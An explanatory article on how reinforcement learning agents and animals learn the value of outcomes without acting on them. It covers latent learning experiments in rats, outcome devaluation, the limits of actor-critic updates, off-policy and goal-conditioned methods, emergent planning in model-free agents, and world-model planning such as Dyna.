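# How reinforcement learning agents learn what an outcome is worth without acting on it

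## What does it mean to learn what an outcome is worth without acting on it?

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent learns to act from the rewards that follow its actions. The agent may be a program playing a board game, a robot arm or a rat in a maze. It usually learns by trial and error, doing more of whatever brought reward. But it can also learn what an outcome is worth by exploring when there is no reward, reaching the outcome without taking the usual actions that lead to it, going over old experience, or reading a description. Only some agents can use this information to change their behaviour before they try the old actions again, depending on what they have stored.

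At each step, the agent is in some state, takes an action, moves to another state and receives a number called the *reward*, which is often zero. An *outcome* is a state or event that the agent may reach and that may carry reward, such as a box at the end of a maze. If the box is emptied, the outcome is the same but its reward has changed. *Value* is the sum of future reward that the agent can expect from a state, or from an action in a state, with later rewards counting for less. Reducing the weight of later rewards is called *discounting*. At a discount of 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it is one step further off and as 8.1 if it is two steps further off. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions.

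Many agents have an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates values and supplies the signal that trains the actor. That signal is usually the temporal-difference (TD) error, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the critic's estimate for the current state. When the error is positive, the result was better than predicted, and the actor becomes more likely to repeat the action. Some agents also learn a *world model*, which predicts the next state and reward that follow an action, but many successful agents don't have one.

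### One choice, two turns

A toy maze shows the problem. The agent starts at S. Going left takes it to a junction L and then to outcome A, which gives a reward of 4. Going right takes it to a junction R and then to outcome B, which gives a reward of 2. The agent receives the reward on entering the outcome and nothing before that, and the discount factor is 0.9. At L, the agent is one move from a reward of 4, so L is worth 4. From S, that reward is one step further away, so going left is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. Going right is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so a well-trained agent goes left.

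Now an experimenter places the agent at L and lets it walk to A, where it finds a reward of 1 instead of 4. The experimenter repeats this a few times, until the agent has learned that L is a poor place to be, and then returns it to S. Going left is now worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and going right is still worth 1.8, so the agent should switch to going right.

Whether the agent switches depends on the form of its knowledge. Suppose all it knows about S is two values, 3.6 for left and 1.8 for right, and nothing has happened at S since it learned them. The value 3.6 doesn't indicate that it came from A, so it stays the same when the agent learns that A now pays less. The agent goes left and collects 1 when it could have had 2. Suppose instead that it knows separately that left leads through L to A and that A pays 1. It can then calculate the new value of left immediately. An agent can change its behaviour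 without new trials only if it can combine knowledge of how to reach an outcome with knowledge of what the outcome is worth.

"Without acting on it" therefore means only that the agent in the example had not gone left from S and got the worse outcome. It had still acted, since it walked from L to A. A change in value also doesn't always change behaviour. If the reward at A had dropped from 4 to 3, the value of going left would have fallen to 2.7, which is still better than 1.8 for the alternative, so an agent that had fully learned the change would still have gone left. It would switch only if the reward at A fell below 2.

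This problem arises in four situations, and an agent may handle one and fail at another. The table shows each situation in the same maze.

| Situation | What the agent knows beforehand | What it then finds out | What should happen to the values at S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrewarded exploration, then reward | Where every turn leads; no reward anywhere so far | A pays 4 | Left rises from 0 to 3.6; right stays at 0 |
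| Reward revaluation | Where every turn leads; A pays 4, B pays 2 | A now pays 1 | Left falls from 3.6 to 0.9; right stays at 1.8 |
| Transition revaluation | The same | L now leads to B, and R to A | Left falls from 3.6 to 1.8; right rises from 1.8 to 3.6 |
| An outcome never experienced | The same, plus a door at L to a place C that it has never entered | C pays 10, according to a description | Left rises from 3.6 to 9; right stays at 1.8 |

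In transition revaluation, the rewards stay the same. A still gives a reward of 4 and B a reward of 2, so an agent that updated only its estimates of what outcomes are worth would miss the change. The unvisited place C poses a different problem. The agent has never received a reward there, so it has to estimate C's value from testimony, resemblance to places it knows, or something built in.

### Rats that learned a maze for nothing

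Psychologists studied this problem decades before there were artificial agents to test. In the early twentieth century, the leading account of animal learning was stimulus-response theory. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes its central claim that, with experience, the representation of a situation becomes more strongly connected to the mechanism that produces a response. Edward Thorndike's law of effect explained how these connections form: a response grows stronger when something satisfying follows it. On this account, a rat learns only a policy. It turns left at a junction because turning left there has been rewarded, and it has no expectation of what it will find. Edward Tolman, at Berkeley, thought that rats learned what leads to what, and that reward mainly affected whether they used that knowledge.

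Hugh Blodgett's 1929 experiment was the first serious test of this idea and gave *latent learning* its name. He ran hungry rats through a maze of six T-shaped units once a day and counted each entry into a blind alley as an error. One group found food at the end from the first day. Another found no food there until the seventh day and ate later in the home cage on the first six. A third group first found food in the maze on the third day. Croake (1973), in *Aprendizaje sin reforzamiento*, a critical review of this literature, reports that the unrewarded rats entered as many blind alleys on day seven as on day one. Once they had found food, their errors fell almost immediately to the level of the rats that had found it from the start.

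If the late-fed rats had learned nothing in their first six days, they should have needed about as many rewarded runs as the control group to get good at the maze. They needed far fewer, so they must have learned something during those six days.

Tolman and C. H. Honzik published the better-known version in 1930, with a longer maze of 14 units. All the rats were hungry and ran the maze once a day. One group always found food in the goal box, one never did, and one found none until day 11. Two of the three groups came from another of their 1930 studies. The textbook chart in Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* shows the late-fed group doing as well on day 12 as the rats that had found food every day. Another chart, Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, covers all 17 days, and in it the late-fed group seems to have done slightly better than the always-fed group over the final week.

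The rats learned much faster than the simplest TD learner would. Its values start at zero and stay there for the ten days without food. When food appears, only the last state before the goal gains value. Value then spreads back one state per run, so it takes about fourteen runs to reach the first junction, whereas the rats needed only one run. Some versions of TD learning credit a whole path at once, but the path a rat took on day 11 still included its wrong turns, which would have gained credit too.

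Croake counts six studies of this design that got Blodgett's result, including Blodgett's own, and two that did not, by Reynolds in 1945 and by Meehl and MacCorquodale in 1949. He attributes the failures to the use of dry food instead of wet mash, and in Reynolds's case also to rats that had already learned other mazes. He may be right, but explanations like these are easy to find after the results are known.

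### Were there rewards that nobody counted?

One detail in the Tolman and Honzik data let behaviourists argue that reward was still involved. Ormrod (2008) points out that both unfed groups, including the rats that never found food in the maze, improved somewhat during the days without reinforcement. On a strict reading of the law of effect, something must have been rewarding them. An obvious candidate was being taken out of the maze at the end of each run and returned to the home cage, where the rats were fed later. If leaving the maze is pleasant, then the goal box was rewarding even without food.

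A stimulus-response theorist could then explain the sudden drop in errors too, without assuming that the rat knows where the food is. *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning* (Philip Jensen, 1957) describes the version that Paul Meehl and Kenneth MacCorquodale proposed. Before the food arrives, the correct turn has built up a slightly stronger habit than the wrong one. Finding food then attaches a food drive to the sights and smells of the maze. Drive multiplies habit, so a small difference becomes a large one. As an invented example, if the correct turn has a habit strength of 0.6 and the blind alley 0.5, the two tendencies differ by 0.1 at a drive of 1, which hardly shows in a wandering rat. At a drive of 5 they differ by 0.5, and errors fall sharply overnight.

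This reasoning risks being circular. If a reward is whatever strengthens behaviour, then any animal that learns must have had a reward, and no experiment could count against the law of effect. Paul Meehl's *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect* (1950) addressed this complaint, which Leo Postman had pressed in a review of the law's history. Meehl required that a reinforcer work across situations, so something that strengthens one response should strengthen others too. Under that rule, the claim that removal from the maze is a reward can be tested.

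In 1940, Claude Buxton answered this objection directly by no longer removing rats from the goal. He let rats live in a 12-unit maze for three nights and fed them in their cages by day. He put them into the maze and took them out at various points, so that they would not associate any one place with escape. Then he made them hungry, put them in the food box, let them eat a few bites and carried them to the start. According to Croake, the rats that had explored the maze did better than those that had not. Philip Jensen repeated the design with 21 rats, which explored for six hours over two days and were taken out from wherever they were when time ran out. Over sixteen test runs, the explorers did better than the controls, a difference significant at the 1% level.

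So removal from the maze cannot be the whole explanation. Jensen thought the rats might have grown tired of the blind alleys, where they had been stuck for a time, and learned to avoid them, so he did not conclude that Tolman was right. In a further study he let rats explore the correct path with no blind alleys open, and in another he removed all the barriers, leaving neither blind alleys nor a single correct path. The explorers did no better than the controls in either study. MacCorquodale and Meehl had reached a similar view in 1951, when hungry rats in a copy of Blodgett's maze came to avoid the blind alleys even though there was no food or water in the maze. They thought that getting out of a dead end was the reward.

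This is a good objection to any maze in which the correct route also has fewer dead ends. It is much weaker against a plain T-maze, where both arms end in a box and neither is wrong until the experimenter makes it so. In 1949, John Seward let rats explore a T-maze for half an hour on each of three days. On the fourth day, after they had explored briefly again and waited, he put each rat directly into one of the two end boxes, where it found food, and then moved it to the start. Most of the rats that had explored the maze chose the side where they had been fed. Control rats, which were treated the same way but had not explored the maze, chose at chance.

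Tolman and Henry Gleitman went further in the same year, with what was in effect an early reward revaluation experiment. Their 25 rats found food in both boxes of a T-maze, and one-way doors and blocked arms ensured that each rat visited each box nine times. The experimenters then moved the boxes to another room, where each rat ate in one box and received an electric shock in the other. Two hours later, with the boxes back in place, 22 of the 25 rats turned away from the side of the shock. If the rats had chosen at random, at least 22 would have turned away from that side about once in 13,000 experiments. A difference in habit could not have guided the choice, because both turns had led to food equally often. No rat had ever turned toward a box and been shocked there, so the rats had to link the turn to the shock without having experienced one after the other.

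Animals in these experiments sometimes failed to use what they had learned about an outcome. Robert Leeper fed and watered rats in distinctive boxes but moved the boxes around the room as he did so, and the rats could not pick the right one in the maze afterwards. Seward's animals fell to chance when he removed either the cues inside the maze or those outside it. Information about an outcome helps an agent only if the agent recognises that outcome as the one its route leads to. In the toy maze, the letter A guarantees this recognition, but a rat in a different room has to work it out, as does an artificial agent that sees camera images instead of letters.

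Croake's conclusion that latent learning is real under careful controls seems fair on the evidence as a whole. The stronger statements in textbooks are harder to defend. Robert Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory psychology texts and objected to the recurring claims that the maze studies prove reinforcement unnecessary for learning and that behavioural theories could not explain the results. Those theories did offer explanations, though they fit Blodgett's maze better than they fit Tolman and Gleitman's.

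The experiments above can be explained without the "cognitive map" that popular accounts attribute to these rats. A list of the form "left at S leads to L, and L leads to A", with no distances or directions, is enough for all of them. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that Tolman himself meant the map as a metaphor. The experiment that did require geometry was his 1946 sunburst maze, in which rats whose route was blocked had to pick a new shortcut toward the food. A recent meta-analysis, *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, finds that this result replicates poorly and that there is little evidence of shortcutting. This weakens the case that rats have a literal map in their heads, but it doesn't affect the studies of unrewarded learning.

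### A bell, a light and a shock

An animal in a maze is always doing something, so a critic can always look for a reward in what it does. Wilfred Brogden's 1939 experiment on *sensory preconditioning* took the action away. He presented dogs with a bell and a light together 200 times, without reward or punishment. Then he paired one of the two with a shock to the paw until the dog lifted its leg at that signal alone. Finally, he presented the other signal, which had never been paired with a shock. The dogs lifted their legs to it far more often than control dogs that had received the shock training but had never been given the bell and light together.

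The controls matter because a nervous dog might flinch at any sudden noise or flash. Comparison with them suggests that the dogs linked two events when neither was worth anything, and that the link became useful only when one of the events acquired a meaning. The procedure has the same form as unrewarded exploration followed by reward, with "the bell goes with the light" in place of "left leads to L". The result is awkward for the hidden-reward objection because, during the pairings, the dog made no response that a reward could have strengthened.

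In *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks* (2025), Lin Zhong, Marius Pachitariu and colleagues recorded from up to 90,000 neurons at once in the visual cortex of mice. Some mice ran through virtual corridors with patterned walls and learned which pattern came with a reward. Others saw the same patterns with no reward. Most of the neural changes the team found in the trained mice also appeared in the unrewarded mice. In a separate behavioural test, mice with earlier unrewarded exposure learned the task faster.

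This is strong evidence that a brain reorganises itself around what it sees, whether or not it is rewarded. It is weaker evidence for the ability that Tolman and Gleitman tested, because the mice still had to learn the task by doing it, though with less practice. An animal may learn a maze quickly because it can already tell the junctions apart or because it already knows where they lead, but only knowing where they lead lets it choose correctly on its first try. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* uses older rat data to show that how an animal explores also matters.

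### Why the test must pay nothing

The design that researchers now treat as standard for reward revaluation came from Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson in 1981, and it goes by the name of *outcome devaluation*. They trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them a second kind free, whatever the rats did. Then, away from the lever, they let the rats eat one of the two foods and followed it with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes a rat sick and puts it off what it has just eaten. For one group the spoiled food was the kind that pressing had earned. For the comparison group it was the free kind. Back at the lever, the rats that had gone off the earned food pressed less. (With changes in hunger or thirst, an animal may first have to taste the outcome in its new state before the change counts, which is known as incentive learning.)

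During that test the lever produced no pellets. The toy maze shows why. Suppose an agent with no world model stores 3.6 for left and 1.8 for right, and moves its estimate halfway toward each new result. It has just learned, from its visits to L, that L is worth only 1. Starting from S, it goes left and reaches L, where the critic compares the expected 3.6 with 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The estimate for left drops to 2.25. That still beats 1.8, so the agent goes left once more, and the estimate drops to about 1.58. From then on it goes right. An experimenter who tallied ten runs would see eight correct choices and might credit the agent with foresight, when in fact it had learned by trial and error from two wrong choices.

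The same risk arises with rats pressing a lever. If pressing had still delivered the pellets that illness had made disgusting, the rats would have tasted them and pressed less for that reason. Leaving the tray empty prevents this, but it also discourages pressing in its own right. The comparison group controls for that effect, because both groups press for nothing and have been ill, and they differ only in which food the illness made disgusting. Adams reported a year later that rats with much longer training kept pressing after the same treatment, so the ability to use new information about an outcome can vary even within one species and one task.

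Emptying the goal boxes is not quite enough when the maze has a point between the choice and the outcome. The agent in the example changed its preference on arriving at L, before it had reached A, because the critic had already lowered its value for L. The first choice at S after the change avoids this problem, and it is what Tolman and Gleitman recorded. With an artificial agent, unlike a rat, the experimenter can also switch learning off during the test and then run as many trials as are needed for the statistical analysis.

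Tolman and Honzik's famous curve does not quite meet this standard. Their rats ran the whole maze on day 11 and found food at the end, so each had already made one rewarded run by day 12. Buxton and Seward instead placed their rats beside the food, so the rats could not have learned the route on the way to it.

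## What can an actor-critic agent learn about outcomes it does not pursue?

In Seward's T-maze test, most of the rats that had explored the maze chose the side where they had just found food. A basic actor-critic agent would fail this test. Food in the end box would raise its critic's estimate of that box's value, but the agent's two learning rules would change nothing at the start of the maze, so it would choose a side at random.

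### Two rules that work one step at a time

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, gives both rules in their standard form. After each step, the critic corrects its value for the state that the agent has just left:

V(s) ← V(s) + α × δ, where δ = r + γ × V(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the state the agent left, s′ the state it reached, r the reward and γ the discount factor. The TD error is δ, and α is the learning rate, a small number that sets how far each error moves the estimate. The actor then uses the same error to change its own adjustable numbers, written θ:

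θ ← θ + β × δ × ∇ log π(a|s)

The term π(a|s) is the probability that the actor gives to action a in state s, and ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction in which to change θ to make that action more likely. A negative error therefore makes the action less likely. The actor's learning rate is β. (Murphy's version also shrinks the actor's updates at later steps of an episode, which makes no difference at S in the toy maze.)

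If the critic is a table with one entry per state, the first rule uses the value of s′ but changes only the entry for s. The second rule contains only the action that the agent took, so the other action's probability changes only because the probabilities must add up to 1. The policy gradient theorem, which justifies the actor's rule, has the same restriction because it averages over the states that the current policy reaches and the actions it chooses there.

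### Eleven trips to a worse outcome

In the toy maze's reward revaluation, the agent starts at L and finds that A gives a reward of 1 instead of 4. The first TD error is 1 − 4 = −3, so at a learning rate of 0.1 the value of L falls to 3.7. After about thirty visits it is down to 1.13. We assume the visits continue until it reaches 1, while the value of S stays at 3.6.

Back at S, the agent goes left. The TD error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 3.6 = −2.7, and the value of S falls by a tenth of that, to 3.33. If the critic stores a value for each action instead of each state, the value of left falls by the same amounts. It is 1.84 after ten trips and 1.75 after the eleventh, when it first drops below the 1.8 for right. By then the agent has collected the worse outcome eleven times, although its critic had the correct value for L before the first of those trips.

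With state values and a separate actor, the change can take much longer. Suppose the actor goes left 99% of the time and also has a learning rate of 0.1. It keeps a preference for each turn, and the softmax formula converts these preferences into probabilities. At 99%, the gradient for left is tiny, so the first bad trip lowers the probability of going left only to about 98.99%. Meanwhile, the critic is lowering its value for S toward 0.9. Once it gets there, the critic predicts the result of going left correctly, so left turns produce no error and stop changing the actor's preferences. The occasional right turn still produces an error of 0.9 × 2 − 0.9 = +0.9. One such turn shifts the preferences more than three times as far as all the disappointing left turns combined, but it happens only about once in a hundred trips. With these numbers, the agent would need several hundred trips before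 it was as likely to go right as left. Designers often add a bonus for unpredictability to the actor's objective, which keeps it trying both turns.

The *eligibility trace*, a fading record of the states the agent recently visited, is a partial remedy. Each TD error updates all the states in the trace at once, so an error at A also updates S in a single run. This speeds up ordinary learning but doesn't help with revaluation, because the algorithm clears the trace at the start of each episode, and an agent that starts at L has no record of S in it.

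### When one state's value changes another's

Most current agents replace the table with a neural network, in which many states share the same weights. Correcting the value of one state therefore also changes the values of similar states, including some the agent has never visited. This is the simplest way for an actor-critic agent to learn about an outcome it has not pursued. If several dark corridors have ended badly, the critic will give a low value to the next dark corridor before the agent enters it.

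But generalizing between similar states can also make the critic's values wrong. Suppose the critic computes each value as a weighted sum of features, and junctions L and R share enough features that 80% of any change at L carries over to R. When L falls by 3, from 4 to 1, R falls by 2.4, from 2 to −0.4, even though R still leads to a reward of 2. Revaluation requires a change at L to update S, because S leads to L, but a network updates whichever states share L's features, whether or not they lead to L.

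Those features differ between the actor and the critic. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) compared agents whose actor and critic shared one set of learned features with agents in which each had its own. The study trained both kinds of agent on Procgen, a suite of 16 video games with many levels each, and estimated how much information the features carried about four things. The table shows how each estimate changed when the features were separate rather than shared, for agents trained with PPO, a widely used actor-critic algorithm.

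| What the features reveal | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the current state | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one state to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether one state directly followed another | −96% | +324% |

The last row matters most for revaluation, because linking S to L requires knowing which state follows which. The separate critic's features carry far more of this knowledge than the actor's, which carry almost none. Garcin and colleagues explain why with an imaginary assembly line, where an agent accepts good parts and rejects faulty ones. The actor only needs to determine whether to accept or reject each part, but the critic has to predict all the reward still to come, so it needs to track how many parts are left.

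The critic's features are correlated with what comes next under the current policy, but the critic cannot use them as a map, because the TD rule has no step that looks up the states leading to L and corrects their values. The study measured information in trained networks without changing any rewards, so it does not show how such agents would perform in a revaluation test.

It did find that the critic affects which outcomes the agent meets. The actor's features carried 37% more information about value even though the two networks shared nothing. The fraction of the available information that these features retained had hardly changed, which suggests that the agent was getting into situations that contained more of it, rather than that the actor had become better at extracting it. The TD errors that the critic sends to the actor had been steering the agent toward experience that helped the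 critic learn, and this generally made performance worse.

### Learning from what someone else did

The critic described so far is *on-policy*, meaning that it estimates how well the agent will do if it keeps behaving as it does now. An off-policy critic can estimate the value of a different policy. The best-known example is Q-learning, which stores a value Q(s, a) for each action and updates it toward r + γ × max Q(s′, a′). The max term is the value of the highest-valued action in the next state, whatever the agent did there. As Murphy points out, the experience can come from any source, such as an older version of the agent or the logs of another system. In the toy maze, an agent that always goes left could learn from another agent's log what going right is worth.

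Replay of the agent's own experience goes some way toward solving the revaluation problem. The memory still contains the step from S to L. Once L is worth 1, replaying that step gives a target of 0.9 for going left, and eleven replays do the work of the eleven trips. DDPG, an off-policy actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions such as steering angles, extends this to the actor. It draws past states from memory and moves the actor's choice in each toward whatever the critic scores higher, so the policy at S can change while the agent is somewhere else. A stored step here does the job of a small piece of world model. (Actor-critics can also train on experience that a full world model imagines.)

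Old memories keep the value of L too high, though, because they include every visit on which A gave a reward of 4. If the agent replays all its visits to A equally often, the value of L settles at the average reward. With 90 old visits and 10 new ones, that average is 3.7, left is worth 3.33, and the agent still prefers left. It would prefer right only if new visits made up more than two thirds of the total.

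Actions that are missing from the data cause a different problem. Suppose L has a door that nobody in the log has opened, and the critic's network happens to value opening it at 10. Q-learning takes the maximum, so L becomes worth 10 and going left from S becomes worth 9. An agent free to act would try the door and correct the estimate, but one learning only from the log can't, so the error persists and spreads backward. Designers respond by restricting the agent to actions that resemble those in the data, or by lowering the estimates for other actions. TD3, a successor to DDPG, trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, which reduces overestimation without removing it.

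The estimates can even grow without limit. A well-known counterexample by Leemon Baird, which Murphy reproduces, has seven states, two actions and a reward of zero everywhere. The correct value of every state is therefore zero, which the critic can represent. The policy being evaluated always takes one action, but the data come from an agent that takes the other action six times out of seven. Under ordinary TD learning, the critic's weights grow to infinity. This risk arises when an agent combines off-policy data, shared weights and targets built from its own estimates. DQN, the Q-learning network known for playing Atari games, reduces the risk by computing the targets with an older, frozen copy of the network.

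### Predicting more than reward

A critic can use the TD rule to predict any signal the agent can observe, not only reward. A *general value function* predicts the discounted sum of a chosen signal under a chosen policy. In 2011, Richard Sutton and colleagues built a system called Horde on this idea. It trained many such predictors in parallel on a robot's single stream of experience, each to predict something different. One might predict how soon the robot would hit a wall if it drove forward. Because the learning was off-policy, this predictor could learn whenever the robot drove forward, even if the robot was following a different policy.

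In the toy maze, a predictor could estimate the discounted number of arrivals at A after a left turn at S, which is 0.9 (one arrival, discounted by one step). This number stays correct when A's reward changes, so multiplying it by the new reward of 1 immediately gives the new value of turning left. The ordinary critic can't be updated this way because it stores only the product of 0.9 and the old reward, 3.6. But the predictor doesn't do the multiplication, so the agent needs another component that stores A's reward, calculates the new value and acts on it. Someone also has to choose in advance what to predict.

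*Goal-conditioned* values take the outcome as an input. The critic estimates how good an action is for reaching a particular goal, and the actor chooses actions for whichever goal it receives. In 2017, Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues showed how such an agent can learn from its failures through *hindsight relabelling*. Suppose the agent sets out for A but ends up at B, so it earns no reward. The algorithm stores the trip as it happened, along with a second copy in which B is the goal and reaching it earns a reward. An off-policy critic learns from both copies. With this method, a simulated robot arm learned to push, slide and pick up objects when it was rewarded only for complete success.

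Of these methods, relabelling comes closest to learning about outcomes the agent does not pursue. After A loses its reward, the agent needs no new practice at reaching B. But it still needs a reason to choose B, and relabelling doesn't provide one, because the invented reward marks arrival and is the same for every goal. The agent also can't relabel a trip to a place it has never reached, such as C. When chance affects the result of an action, the agent can also overrate a route. If a door opens one time in ten, the trips that got through are relabelled as successes at reaching the far side, while many that failed are relabelled as successes at reaching somewhere else.

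### Watching without knowing the actions

A recording of another agent often shows what happened without showing which commands produced it. In *Learning Value Functions from Undirected State-Only Experience*, Chang, Gupta and Gupta (2022) asked whether an agent could still learn values from such a recording. They give the example of a viewer who watches someone in a kitchen and can tell that reaching for the microwave's handle is a better way to open it than reaching for the buttons, without knowing which muscles the person moved.

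Treating every transition as the same action doesn't work well. Suppose a film shows an agent in the toy maze after A has fallen to 1, and the agent goes left nine times in ten. If all its moves carry one label, the learner values S at the average of what that agent got, 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.99. To find the best available value, 1.8, the learner has to recognise that the film shows two different moves from S.

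Chang and colleagues' method, Latent Action Q-learning, creates its own action labels. A network learns to predict the next state from the current one and a label from a small set, and each transition gets whichever label makes the prediction most accurate. Q-learning then runs on the labelled record. They proved that the optimal values are the same as with the true labels if every invented action behaves exactly like some real action in that state and every real action has at least one counterpart. In a six-by-six grid, the values were still correct when each action was randomly split into four, but wrong when half the labels were replaced with random ones.

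Tests in five settings compared the method's ranking of states with a reference ranking, in most cases from a critic that had seen the real actions. A rank correlation of 1 means identical order. In realistic indoor navigation, the method's correlation was 0.93, against 0.64 for a single label. In a kitchen task with a robot arm, the gap was small, 0.91 against 0.86. In a navigation test with a near and a far goal, where the filmed agent preferred the far one, the method scored 0.82 and the single label 0.53 on a scale that rewards reaching the goal by a short path. An earlier method scored 0.95, but it needed 40,000 steps of the agent's own interaction to work out the missing actions.

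These agents learned values for outcomes they had never reached themselves, which the rats in the maze experiments did not have to do. But the record has to include the rewards, and the values are reliable only for states that appear in it. Inventing actions also requires assuming that each action has one fixed result. And an agent cannot work out how to move from values alone. The viewer of the maze film knows that R is better than L but not which command leads to R. To connect values to commands, Chang and colleagues either gave the agent further practice, with the learned values as extra reward, or used existing controllers whose results the agent could predict.

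### Changing behaviour with fixed weights

All these methods revise a stored value or policy by changing weights. A recurrent network can also store information in its activity, which it carries from one step to the next. If it receives its last action and reward as inputs, it can use that activity to track which actions have been leading to reward.

*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) gives the example of a choice between two levers. Each lever gets a new probability of paying out at the start of an episode and keeps it until the end. An actor-critic algorithm trains a recurrent network over many episodes. Within an episode the weights do not change, yet the network tries both levers and comes to favour the better one. *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2018) describes this as one learning algorithm,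 which slowly adjusts the weights, giving rise to a faster one that runs in the network's activity.

The idea has been applied to the *two-step task*, a standard test of planning in people. Each first-stage option usually leads to one of two second-stage states and occasionally to the other, and the chance of reward in each state changes over time. Suppose the agent picks option 1, which usually leads to state X, but this time lands in state Y and finds a reward. An agent that repeats rewarded actions would pick option 1 again, while a planner would pick option 2 because it usually leads to Y. The trained recurrent network behaved like the planner, although the actor-critic algorithm that trained it had no world model.

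This resembles revaluation, since the network changes its first choice because of something it learned at the second stage, but a simpler rule can produce the same behaviour. If the links between the first choice and the second stage never change, an agent can learn the habit "after a reward in Y, pick option 2", which looks very much like planning. For this reason, *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022), citing earlier work on fixed links, used a version of the task in which the links can change too. A recurrent network has many episodes to learn such a habit, so good performance with fixed links doesn't show that it works out the consequences of its choices.

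The range of mazes used in training also limits what the network can do. If it had trained on thousands of toy mazes in which the rewards at A and B varied, and had sometimes started at L, it could have learned to go right once it had found a poor reward at A. Training would not have taught it to respond to such a change if the reward at A had been 4 in every episode. The network also has to keep its activity between the visit to L and the return to S, but many training set-ups reset that activity at the start of each episode.

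### Plans inside a network without a world model

The best evidence that such a network can work out consequences comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a type of recurrent agent that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The agent is *model-free*, meaning it has no separate world model, but it performs three rounds of internal processing before each move.

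Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the network's activity at each square of the board. One probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto the square and from which direction, and another whether it would push a box off the square and which way. Both did far better than probes given only the board. Combined across all squares, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, often before the agent had moved. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, which gave it fifteen more rounds of processing, the routes predicted its later actions better.

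A probe might pick up information that the network never uses, so the team also changed the network's activity directly. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then marked the short route as unused and the first step of the long route as planned. The agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they altered. Random changes of similar size worked about 30% of the time. Redirecting a box worked less often, in 56% to 81% of cases, but random changes again did much worse. These results are strong evidence that the plans guide behaviour. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans and drops bad ones is weaker, because it consists mainly of examples in which a route changed after an apparent dead end.

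An agent like this can respond to some changes without new trials. In examples where walls appeared or disappeared during a level, it adapted its plans, which is close to transition revaluation when the agent can see the change. Bush and colleagues did not test a change in reward. If one of the four targets began to carry a penalty, the board would look the same, and the agent would presumably keep planning to push a box onto that target until further training changed its weights.

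## How does a world model let an agent revise values without new actions?

An agent with a world model stores what it knows about the toy maze in two parts. One part predicts the next state, so left at S leads to L and then A, and right leads to R and then B. The other part, the reward predictor, gives 4 for A and 2 for B. When the agent starts at L and finds a reward of 1 at A, only the reward predictor's entry for A is wrong.

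Correcting that entry doesn't by itself change the agent's behaviour. The agent may still have a stored value of 3.6 for going left. It can either ignore the stored value and calculate a new one when it has to choose (*decision-time planning*), or use the model between choices to correct the stored value.

### Looking ahead at the moment of choice

A planning agent at S follows each action through the model and calculates

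Q(s, a) = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Q-learning uses this target too, but here r and s′ are predictions, and the agent repeats the calculation at s′ until it reaches an outcome. Going left gives 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and going right gives 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the agent goes right on its first try.

The same calculation handles transition revaluation and unrewarded exploration because it uses the model's current predictions. For the unvisited place C, the calculated value is only as accurate as the reward predictor's estimate.

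The drawback of searching a world model is the amount of calculation. A tree with 14 successive choices between two options has 16,384 routes, and the agent has to search it again at every visit unless it stores the answer. In *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) note that such searches take time and working memory and may be impossible to complete in wide, deep trees.

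A common shortcut is to look a few steps ahead and use the critic's stored value for everything after that. This works in the toy maze because the agent's visits to L have already lowered L's stored value to 1. But suppose two more places, X and Y, lie between S and L, so that going left leads through X, Y and L to A. When A gave a reward of 4, L was worth 4, Y 3.6, X 3.24 and going left from S about 2.92. An agent that looks only one step ahead from S still goes left, because it uses the old value of X and doesn't search far enough to reach L, where the value has changed.

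### Updating stored values between choices

Richard Sutton's Dyna, which he proposed in 1990, does the calculation in advance. The version called Dyna-Q repeats four steps:

1. Take an action and observe the next state and the reward.
2. Update the stored value of that action by Q-learning.
3. Record the next state and reward in the model.
4. Pick a state visited earlier and an action already tried there. Look up what the model predicts, and update the action's value as if the step had just happened. Do this a fixed number of times.

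Suppose the agent has learned that A gives a reward of 1 but has not been back to S. In step 4 it picks S and left. The model predicts L and no immediate reward, and L is worth 1, so the target is 0.9. If the learning rate is 1, which is safe when each action always has the same result, this simulated update replaces 3.6 with 0.9. When the agent next arrives at S, it compares 0.9 with 1.8 and goes right without any search. At a learning rate of 0.1 it would need eleven simulated updates, as many as the actor-critic agent needed real trips, but it would lose no reward while making them.

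Replaying the stored step from S to L would produce the same update, but a replay memory also keeps the outdated visits to A. The simplest Dyna model has one entry for each action, so the new reward overwrites the old one. (If rewards vary by chance, the model has to average them, and the designer must decide how quickly it forgets.)

### Which values to update first

With X and Y in the maze, one simulated update at S is no longer enough. The target for left at S depends on the value of X, which depends on Y, which depends on L. If the agent works backward from L, it needs three updates, setting Y to 0.9, X to 0.81 and left at S to about 0.73. If it works forward, its first updates at S and X change nothing because each uses the old value of the next state. It has to go through the sequence twice and then update S once more, for a total of seven updates. If it picks at random from the six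 actions in this maze, it needs 18 updates on average. In a model with 1,000 actions, the same three corrections would take about 3,000 random picks.

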